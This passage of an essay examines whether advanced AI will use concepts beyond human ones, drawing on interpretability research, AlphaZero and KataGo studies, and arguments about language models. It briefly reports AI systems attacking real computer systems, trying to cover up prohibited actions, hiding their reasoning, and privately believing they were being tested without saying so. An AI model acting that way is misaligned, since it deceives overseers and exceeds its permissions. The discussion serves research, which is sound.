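Later work gave reasons to doubt that the patterns are better concepts than human ones. In a 2019 reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify normal images, so at least some adversarial examples are just errors. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues tested the patterns with networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of an image. The patterns were of little use to these networks, while features that people can see were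 useful across the different kinds of training. The faint patterns seem to be shortcuts for one kind of task. A network can use them to reach the same answers as people in a different way, but they would probably not take it far beyond human ability.

### Shah's answer and Hobson's replies

Shah had predicted something like this. In the AI Impacts interview, he argued that a system trained on a narrow range of examples can rely on many features that people ignore because they work badly outside that range. As systems learned from a wider range of examples, he expected them to use features more like ours, such as objects, causes, three-dimensional space and deception, which would make them easier to interpret. He called this mostly an intuition. When an interviewer asked why better systems wouldn't move beyond human features to some other set, Shah said he thought they eventually would, but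 would use ours first.

Donald Hobson, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, disagreed in an exchange with Shah. He argued that ImageNet networks were about as accurate as people, so they should make similar mistakes if the world itself determined the right concepts. He did not find the mistakes very similar, though he granted that some, such as taking dark shiny stone for a sea lion, were not totally inhuman. Shah replied that the same networks were far below human level at other visual tasks. He said their low-level concepts, such as edges and curves, were recognizable, but their high-level concepts were strange because they were bad, and worked only because ImageNet was so narrow.

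Shah's main argument was that people have presumably missed useful alien concepts because they lacked enough data, computation, logic or some other resource, and that an AI would face the same constraint. An early AI with no more of these resources than people would therefore be unlikely to find concepts that all of humanity had missed.

Hobson had several replies:

- People went without entropy and inclusive genetic fitness for most of history, though both are very useful, until an unusual thinker or a mass of evidence turned up. If there were categories as useful as "tree" that people could not conceive of, we wouldn't know.
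- An equally good concept need not have the same edges. One could redraw "bird" to leave out the ostrich and include the platypus.
- If networks' concepts were merely worse than adults' concepts, small children should have similar ones. If they differ from children's too, there must be more than one set of concepts at the same low level, and there are probably several at the level of a clever adult.
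- A system would be hard to understand even if only some of its concepts were unfamiliar, for example if a third were below human level, a third at it and a third above.

The comparison with children is clever but inconclusive. The difference could arise because children move around, handle objects and watch them from every side, while an ImageNet network is trained only on labelled still photographs. The history of entropy is a better objection to Shah. Physicists in the 1850s needed little data or computation to arrive at the concept, but they had to be working on heat engines and to look at them in the right way. An AI might find the right way to look at something sooner than people do.

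Shah's argument also assumes that AI and people face the same resource limits. But a network can learn from more photographs than anyone could look at in a lifetime, and a program that plays against itself can produce as many games as its developers will pay for. In biology or politics, new evidence may take months or years to collect. If limited resources keep concepts at the human level, AI should go beyond human concepts first in fields where examples are plentiful and easy to collect.

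### Whether the world favors certain concepts

Shah's view is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, an idea of the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. According to this hypothesis, many concepts are not quirks of human psychology, because the world itself favors them and very different minds will converge on them. A container of gas has an enormous number of molecules, but almost everything about how it affects distant objects depends on a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. If $X$ is the full state of the gas, $Y$ is something far away that it affects, and $f(X)$ is a short summary, then approximately

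$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X))$$

Any mind, biological or artificial, that wants to predict $Y$ with little computation has a reason to learn the summary $f(X)$. Wentworth hypothesizes that most everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a 2024 post, Wentworth traces most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky to this question. If the hypothesis holds, he thinks people could translate most of their concepts faithfully, and at reasonable length, into the terms a strong AI uses internally. If it fails badly, he thinks an AI could not even represent what people mean by their instructions, and he would then find a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right at perhaps 10 to 20%.

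Yudkowsky had written that an AI would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale", but he was more moderate in the discussion below Wentworth's post. He said he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the natural world that it has to predict. He expected larger differences in concepts about what one can do with things, and the largest in concepts that partly describe the thinker. For example, he thought an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", since ease is not a property of the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them.

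Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that an AI will need such concepts anyway if it has to predict people. Knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps in predicting the mistakes students will make on it. Likewise, a clear idea of what people are trying to say about their values helps in predicting what they will say when they struggle to describe them.

Even if Wentworth's hypothesis is true, it gives little support to the speed-only view. It implies that a strong AI will have most of our concepts, but not that it will have only those. Temperature was a good summary of a gas before anyone had thought of it, and there may be many good summaries that nobody has thought of yet. If the hypothesis is true, though, any new concepts that take AI beyond people are more likely to be teachable than unteachable, because people can often learn a short summary that makes prediction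 easier.

### Dogs, physics and pawns

The two sides may each be right about different concepts. Del Rivo divides concepts into perceptual, theoretical and specialized ones, and expects a different outcome for each.

Perceptual concepts apply to things people can see or touch, such as dogs, tables and the color red. A weak network may identify dogs by a confused mixture of cues, and a stronger one may use features much like ours. Del Rivo doubts that a still stronger network would use more alien features, because there may be no better features for identifying what people call a dog than the ones people use. The final fall in Olah's curve might therefore not happen for these concepts.

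People keep replacing their theoretical concepts, including those of mathematics and physics, with better ones. People today have much better concepts of matter and motion than the ancient Greeks had, but not a much better concept of dogs. Del Rivo therefore expects an AI that passes the human level to improve on theoretical concepts too, unless something about its design prevents it.

Specialized concepts serve invented purposes. Nobody would group pieces of wood as pawns without the game of chess, but within the game the concept lets a player ignore the wood's irrelevant properties. Del Rivo thinks an advanced AI would keep inventing such concepts for activities that people have never thought of. These concepts might be hard for people to guess, since there is little reason to have them outside those activities.

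This division weakens image recognition as evidence about AI in general. Image networks mostly learn perceptual concepts, and people usually supply their labels, so both sides should expect the networks' concepts to match human ones closely. Entirely alien concepts in these networks would have seriously challenged Shah and Wentworth's position, but the modest similarity Olah found is weak evidence about whether an AI's concepts in physics would resemble ours.

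### Readable neurons in 2026

Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Olah on InceptionV1, returned to it in October 2026 and came to doubt the middle of the curve. One of its neurons had become famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took this as a sign of superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. If networks did this freely, knowing what one neuron responded to would reveal little about how the network thinks. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. It also responds to foxes and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes push its activation the other way.

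In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports retraining InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary design improvements from later networks. He and his colleagues could interpret almost no neurons in the original's last layer, but could easily interpret 99 to 100% of those in the new version's. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

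Olah had attributed the confused concepts in mid-sized networks to a lack of capacity. If Cammarata is right, lack of capacity makes concepts coarser but not confused, and the confusion came from fixable design flaws. AlexNet and InceptionV1 differ in design as well as in power, so the original comparison could not show which explanation was right. Cammarata's result removes much of the support for a dip in clarity at medium size. It is weaker evidence about what happens above human level, because sorting photographs into human categories does not bring a network above that level.

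Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. He extends it to language models, estimating that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in one model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. He thought its definition of a single job was too loose. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Nanda also worries that a neuron for pointed objects could mean something quite different when it fires with another neuron, such as one for socks.

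Other results from the following month support parts of the claim. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

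But an explanation made of readable parts can still be very long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold. An explanation of one prediction would therefore have to cover far more neurons in the larger model, even if each neuron were clear. This would produce a slope like the one Olah expected without any single concept being alien.

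Nanda's objection matters for new concepts too, because people usually build new concepts out of old ones. A prime number is a whole number with exactly two divisors, and someone could understand "whole number", "two" and "divisor" without having thought of primes. A network whose neurons all have familiar meanings could combine those meanings in a way no person has. Neurons that people can understand are therefore better evidence that a network has no concepts people couldn't learn than that it has no new concepts they could learn.

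### The conjecture that there are no alien concepts

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state the hope behind this research as a conjecture. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behavior by the steps it carries out internally. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" holds that humans can understand whatever a network has learned that generalizes to new cases. In effect, this would mean that such networks contain no concepts that humans can't be taught.

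Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless the principle is true. That is a good reason for researchers to state the principle openly, but it is not evidence that the principle is true. The principle also allows for AI to have better concepts than people have now. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation depends partly on which concepts the recipient already has, and they mention further work on teaching people the concepts of machines. The principle could be true even if the speed-only view is false, and the same applies to Deutsch's argument from universality, on which they partly draw. The faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied are a difficult case for the principle, because they carry over to new photographs and people can't readily see them.

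They also give three conditions for saying that a network represents something, which help to answer Filan's complaint that the network's concepts may only appear familiar. The activations must carry information about the thing, the network must use that information, and changing the activations must be able to make the network misrepresent the thing. Finding a neuron that activates on pictures of dogs establishes only the first condition. To establish the others, researchers have to remove or replace the activation and see whether the network's answers change as expected.

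Researchers probably won't be able to apply such tests to every concept in a leading model soon. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic, which Olah had since co-founded, made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

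The change of priorities is weak evidence that the concepts in today's models are alien. Lindsey gives mostly practical reasons for it, including cases where AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions. Models have also become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can rely less on reading what a model writes. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to produce, but that could be because models have so many parts.

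Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a set of activations in text, and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the text must have preserved. The method helped Anthropic find cases where a model believed it was being tested but did not say so. But the text is always in ordinary language, so it would have to describe at length any concept that has no name, replace it with a familiar one or omit it. Researchers could look for such concepts in the part of the activations that the second copy fails to reconstruct, although some of that will be noise and some will be ordinary detail that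 didn't fit in the description.

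## Go and chess programs: calculation, judgement and what grandmasters learned

A network trained to win a board game is more likely to go beyond people's concepts than one trained to reproduce people's labels, because its training rewards only winning. Games also let researchers measure speed and judgement separately. The strongest Go and chess programs combine a network, which estimates how good a position is without looking ahead, with a search through possible continuations. Researchers can shorten the search or switch it off and see how well the program still plays.

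In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles. Early versions of AlphaGo first learned from thousands of human games (Google DeepMind, 2017). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and played only against itself.

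Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it works. A single network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. This is the program's judgement. The search then runs many short simulations. Each starts from the current position $s$ and follows one line of play, at every step taking the move $a$ with the highest score:

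$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$P$ is the probability the network initially gives the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $Q$ is the average value of the positions it has led to, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus that rises with $P$ and shrinks as the search tries the move more often. Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position and $c$ is 1. The network gave move A a probability of 50%, and the search has tried it 79 times, with an average value of 0.10. The network gave move B only 5%, and the search has tried it four times, with an average value of 0.20. Move A scores about 0.16 and move B scores 0.30, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps doing well, the search will come to prefer it to A, even though the network initially gave it a much lower probability.

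When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update the averages for the moves that led there. During training, the program spent about 0.4 seconds per move running 1,600 simulations. In competitive play, it chooses the move it has tried most often in its simulations.

The network learns from the search. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's preferences $\pi$, and its value $v$ comes closer to the actual result $z$. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the objective is

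$$(z - v)^2 - \pi \cdot \log p$$

where $p$ is the list of move probabilities. In this way, training turns calculation into judgement. If the search finds that an unpromising move is good, the next network will rate that kind of move higher at first sight, and the next search will start from better guesses. The first version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. At around 200 moves a game, that comes to roughly 1.5 trillion simulations. Developers now use reward to train language models too, but few of their tasks have a verdict as cheap and certain as the result of a game of Go.

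### Strength with and without search

Silver and colleagues trained a larger version for 40 days and measured its strength with Elo ratings, which players also use in chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. The network alone, always playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055, so the search clearly made a very large difference. A gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone should beat the full program about once in 211,000 games, though this figure is an extrapolation because nobody played that many games.

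It also raised the program from below the best humans to far above them. According to *truth from zero* (2017), a post on a blog about the theory of computing, the rating of 5,185 was more than 1,500 points above the best human players, so they must have been below 3,700. The network alone was about 600 points weaker than those players and would win on average about three games in 100 against them.

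The network was rated on games it played without searching ahead, while human ratings come from games in which players think ahead for hours. These numbers therefore support the speed-only view less than they seem to. A professional who had to play every move at a glance would do much worse, so the network's judgement at a glance may well have been better than any person's. It was rated only 89 points below the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion using search on 176 graphics processors.

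The results of the search also depend on what the network has learned. Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's self-taught one, to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted a professional's move in 54% of positions, compared with 49% for the self-taught network. But after less than 24 hours of training, the self-taught program was ahead when the two played each other. Speed can't explain this result, because both programs used a similar search and had the same thinking time. Silver and colleagues concluded that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

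Improving the network's design had a similar effect. Two changes from the older AlphaGo network each added about 600 points at the same thinking time, although some of the second gain came from faster computation.

### A thousandth as many positions

Long before AlphaGo, chess programs beat the best players in the way the speed-only view describes. Deep Blue, which defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, note that such programs relied largely on chess knowledge that human experts had written into them. Programmers supplied rules for tasks such as counting the pieces and judging the safety of the king, and the machine applied these rules to far more positions than any player could. A program can therefore surpass people through speed alone,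 at least in chess, though Deep Blue did so without deep learning.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that could also learn chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish, a champion program that at the time still used handwritten rules. *truth from zero* reports that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, it won 155 games and lost six. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, and Stockfish about 60 million.

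Stockfish examined a thousand times as many positions as AlphaZero, but it did not use a thousand times as much compute, because AlphaZero's large network needed much more arithmetic per position than Stockfish's few hundred rules. Still, if the two programs had judged positions equally well, Stockfish should have won. AlphaZero won, so it must have got more out of each position. It might have weighed familiar concepts more accurately or used better ones, and the match could not show which. Speed remained useful afterwards. Stockfish's developers later added a small, fast neural network, and the program still searched very large numbers of positions.

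### Exchanging search for training

If training turns calculation into judgement, more training should reduce the need for search. Andy Jones tested this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He chose small boards so that he could train many programs with little compute. He gave AlphaZero-style programs different amounts of training compute and different amounts of search during play. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a program reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one position per move.

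In games like those Jones studied, developers can get the same strength from a weak network with a long search or a strong network with a short one, and only the first resembles a fast human. Jones's boards were at most nine cells across, and the rate at which network strength substitutes for search could be different in a larger game or outside games.

Go programs can now play well with much less search than they once needed. KataGo, an open-source program, learns much as AlphaGo Zero did. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo's strongest network at the time had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. One passage describes this network without search as competitive with top professionals, while another describes it as comparable to one of the hundred best players in Europe, a much lower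 standard. With a little search, it is clearly superhuman. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 simulations per move.

A professional with several minutes for a move can probably read out 64 positions, so when KataGo is also limited to 64, most of its lead must come from better judgement of each position. This does not fully test the speed-only view, because nobody has given a team of professionals a month for every move, without computers, to see whether they could hold out against KataGo. Better judgement might also consist of familiar concepts applied more reliably, so researchers had to look at the concepts themselves.

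### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so any such concepts must have developed through playing against itself.

They defined a concept as a formula that assigns a number to any position. A simple one gives 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others came from Stockfish's rules, such as its scores for king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). For each concept $c$, they passed up to 100,000 positions from human games through the network, recorded the activations $z$ in one layer, and fitted a linear probe, which is a set of weights $w$ that makes $w \cdot z$ as close as possible to $c$. If the probe predicts the concept well in new positions, the layer contains the information in an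 easily readable form. They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of training.

Most concepts were hard to read from the network before training, but many became much easier to read after around 32,000 training steps, usually in the first half of the layers. McGrath and colleagues also tested how well piece counts alone could predict the network's estimate of who was winning. During training, the weight of each piece settled near the value taught in beginners' books, where a queen is worth about nine pawns. The weights were similar in three separate training runs, which supports Wentworth's view that very different minds will arrive at some of the same concepts.

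The choice of openings was less uniform. In one common opening, Black has two main replies that many experts now consider equally good. Two of AlphaZero's training runs gave about 90% of the probability to one reply, the Berlin defense, and two others gave nearly as much to the alternative. Human players thought for many years that the Berlin was slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. Recorded human games began with an overwhelming preference for moving the king's pawn and grew more varied over five centuries, while AlphaZero started by trying everything and narrowed its choices.

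A few concepts followed a path like Olah's curve. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to read from AlphaZero's network as the program improved, then harder again. Its score for material, the total value of the pieces, also became harder to read from the last layers after about 100,000 training steps. The network may have replaced these human formulas with better ones, but most other concepts did not become harder to read, and Stockfish's formula for threats only roughly matches what a grandmaster means by a threat.

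A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The human concepts also accounted for only part of the network. McGrath and colleagues broke the activations down into recurring patterns without choosing concepts in advance, and left most of the patterns in the later layers unexplained.

### Extracting concepts that human games lacked

Several of the same researchers then looked for what was missing from human chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues described the project in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, and in a 2025 journal article, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, a list of numbers $v$ that they multiplied with the activations $z$ to measure how strongly the concept was present. They extracted concepts in four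 steps.

1. Find positions that are hard even for AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues took two late versions of the network, one 75 points stronger than the other, and kept positions where the two preferred different moves.
2. Compare good plans with worse ones. In each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior lines. The researchers looked for a direction $v$ along which the preferred line scored higher at every step, $v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-}$, and chose the simplest one, with as many zeros as possible. For concepts that a good plan avoids, they reversed the inequality.
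3. Test whether the concept is teachable. They collected other positions that fitted the same direction and used some of them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which had agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the moves. They kept the concept if the student then did better on examples it had not seen.
4. Test whether the concept is new. They worked out which directions the network needed to describe grandmasters' games and which it needed to describe AlphaZero's own. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions described it better.

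The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than two in 100 remained. To check the third step, the researchers also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less than with the selected examples.

The fourth step has some independent support. In one of the last main layers, the network's representations of positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 separate directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. The positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied, so the extra directions probably came from something the network computed about the positions. But the comparison covers only what appeared in grandmasters' games, and a player can know an idea without having used it in a recorded game, so a concept could pass the novelty test even if players already knew it.

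In one example, White makes a move that looks like a waste of time. White sends a bishop forward to attack a knight, Black drives the bishop away by advancing a pawn, and the bishop retreats to a square it could have gone to directly. The grandmaster who saw this position moved the bishop straight to that square. But the advanced pawn leaves Black's king slightly weaker, and a few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. White loses nine points of material by the usual count and gains six. White does not win anything back at once, but continues to bring out pieces with a better position.

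Players already know every part of this plan, including how to provoke weaknesses and that a queen is sometimes worth giving up. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts often combine known ideas in unusual ways, and that it is unclear exactly what the examples of this one have in common. A defender of the speed-only view could call it a new combination of old concepts that AlphaZero found by searching more. But new concepts often consist of familiar parts, as the concept of a prime number does. If the examples share a pattern that no player had noticed before and that helps players choose moves in new positions, that pattern is a new, teachable concept even though nobody can name it. One way to test this is to see whether players can learn it.

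### Teaching four world champions

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters. According to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), each had won a world title in classical, blitz or women's chess. Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

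| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from 25% correct to 47%. They called some of the ideas "clever" and one of the moves "not natural". Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. A short look at AlphaZero's solutions helped the grandmasters find moves of a kind they had mostly missed, despite years of training at the highest level.

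The study is too small to show much more than that such teaching is possible. Only one grandmaster tried each concept, with only four puzzles per phase, so a change of one or two correct answers could easily be due to luck or a difference in the puzzles' difficulty. There was no comparison group of grandmasters who tried the second set without seeing AlphaZero's solutions to the first. The grandmasters may also have learned more generally to expect a strange move. Schut and colleagues consider this possible but think it less likely with players who constantly look for unobvious ideas. I would want a second group to study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, to separate this explanation from learning the concepts themselves.

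The study also provides limited evidence about unteachable concepts, because its teachability filter kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from a few examples. The rejected 97.6%, which nobody tried to teach to a grandmaster, may have included ideas that AlphaZero uses but people could never learn, as well as familiar ideas and patterns that applied to only one position.

Hewitt and colleagues say the concepts that passed are alien but learnable, and argue that people will need new words for such ideas. Chess players already use words like "fork" and "pin" for patterns that would otherwise take a long explanation. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest a chess program that could talk with a player, find out what they already understand and choose puzzles to suit. Until someone builds and tests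 such a tutor, it remains unclear how much more of AlphaZero's chess people could learn.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence from many more players. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo's network, which had learned from human games, estimated that a human would play the move about once in 10,000 times, so AlphaGo chose it because of its search. Taken on its own, move 37 could therefore be a product of calculation. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a general concept may lie behind it, but note that nobody has yet identified that concept.

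AlphaGo Zero's training is more informative. The program rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals had developed over generations, played them for a while, and then came to prefer previously unknown variations. If the new variations were only lucky finds in particular positions, human players could have copied them without improving elsewhere.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) compared more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have made. The professionals' decisions improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared. They also played more moves that had not occurred in earlier games, and these new moves were good more often than before.

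This comes close to the test of the speed-only view. For more than six decades, thousands of professionals had as much time as they wanted to study the game, and they shared what they found. If they had lacked only time, their play should not have improved so soon after they saw how a program played. However, professionals could also use the new programs to prepare for games, so some of the improvement may come from memorized openings. But they still had to choose their own moves once a game left their preparation, and they probably learned some general ideas about which positions are good.

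### The encircling groups that programs misjudge

The same kind of program can also lack a concept that beginners have. Wang and colleagues used about 14% of KataGo's training compute to train an opponent solely to find weaknesses in KataGo. The opponent lost even to amateurs, but it beat KataGo in 97% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat any human.

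The opponent exploited a mistake KataGo made with large groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo let the opponent surround such a group, and often estimated its own chance of winning at 99% until one move before losing it. Amateurs understand that a ring of stones, like any other group, is in danger when it runs out of empty points. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy by studying the games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a head start with which a professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other people used the same weakness to beat several other leading Go programs.

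More calculation helped surprisingly little. With a million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 82% of its games to the specialized opponent, and with ten million it lost 72%. At ten million, it was searching more than 2,000 times as many positions as before, and a single move can take over an hour on a good home computer. It kept losing because its network misjudged the positions the search reached. A person who has the right concept can see the danger without this search.

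The contest was arguably unfair, because the opponent played a very large number of games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its losses. Someone who played millions of games against a professional who forgot each one might also find some strange weaknesses. The more serious problem for KataGo appeared when its developers let it learn from its losses.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings of stones. The updated program soon beat the original opponent almost every time, but researchers could train the opponent a little further and win again with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues repeated this against the strongest KataGo network of May 2024, which had received much more of the special training. Their program won 56% of games even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move.

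They then tried nine rounds in which KataGo and the opponent took turns training against each other. The final version of KataGo defended well against every earlier opponent, but the last opponent still won 42% of games when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. A newly trained opponent, which used less than 5% of the compute used to train KataGo, won 81% when KataGo ran 512. To a human player, the rings looked much the same and were about equally easy to handle. The network had apparently learned to deal with particular rings without forming the general concept.

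One suspected cause was KataGo's type of network, which combines information from neighboring points first and passes it across the board layer by layer. This might make it hard to follow a long ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. It reached professional level but had the same weakness. They now think the likely cause is self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely encounter such rings, and when it does, both sides misjudge them in the same way. This fits Shah's account of image networks, in which narrow training produces concepts that work only within a limited range.

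A program can have this weakness and still have learned new concepts. Many professionals had studied with KataGo since 2019, and it could show them better moves than any human teacher. It misjudged rings all that time, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the mistake before they did. KataGo's judgement was better than a professional's in positions that its training covered well, but worse than an amateur's in some that it did not. Neither a human who only thought faster nor a mind whose concepts were all better than ours would play so unevenly.

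## Language models trained on human writing

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, so nothing tied its concepts to those of human players. Language models, by contrast, learn mostly from human writing, which makes them the strongest case for the speed-only view. This argument applies best to base models, which are trained only to predict text. Developers usually then train them further with rewards, which gives them a way to depart from their human sources.

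### The ceiling argument

Given the beginning of a text, a base model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the token the writer put next. According to the ceiling argument, a model that learns to predict the next token perfectly will have learned only the writers' concepts, because people write with the concepts they have.

Such a model could still outdo any single person. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that a chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well. It has also trained on far more text than anyone could read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about three billion words in 70 years. OLMo-7B, a small open model that Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, trained on about 2.5 trillion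 tokens, hundreds of times as much. But the view that AI will surpass humans only through speed and compute already allows for advantages in breadth, memory and speed.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a simple version of the argument. Suppose $k$ people each respond to a situation $x$ in their own way, and $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that person $i$ gives response $y$. A model that learns perfectly from equal numbers of everyone's responses will reproduce the average:

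$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

If each response earns a score, the model's expected score is the average of the expected scores of the people it learned from, so it cannot be higher than the best person's.

The proof assumes that everyone is equally likely to respond to every situation, and that the model gives each response with exactly the probability it predicts. Without these assumptions, the model can do better than all its sources, though not necessarily by having new concepts.

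### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky disputed the ceiling argument in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, by pointing out that predicting what someone will write can take more ability than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. Someone writing an entry can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633, but a model has to factor 8,633 to predict the 89 that follows. If the primes have several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product.

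More ordinary texts can be just as hard to predict. The results section of a scientific paper reports an experiment's outcome, which perhaps nobody could have predicted. A person may spend an hour writing a rap verse, but the model has to predict each token of it with a fixed amount of computation. The model also has to predict the exact mistakes people make.

In Yudkowsky's last example, someone makes up a string of nonsense words ending in "mongo", and a mind that knows the speaker well enough gives that last word a 20% chance. Training would reward this heavily. The penalty for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so raising that probability from 0.001% to 20% reduces the penalty by about 14 bits. Yudkowsky concludes that the models' training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking as humans do.

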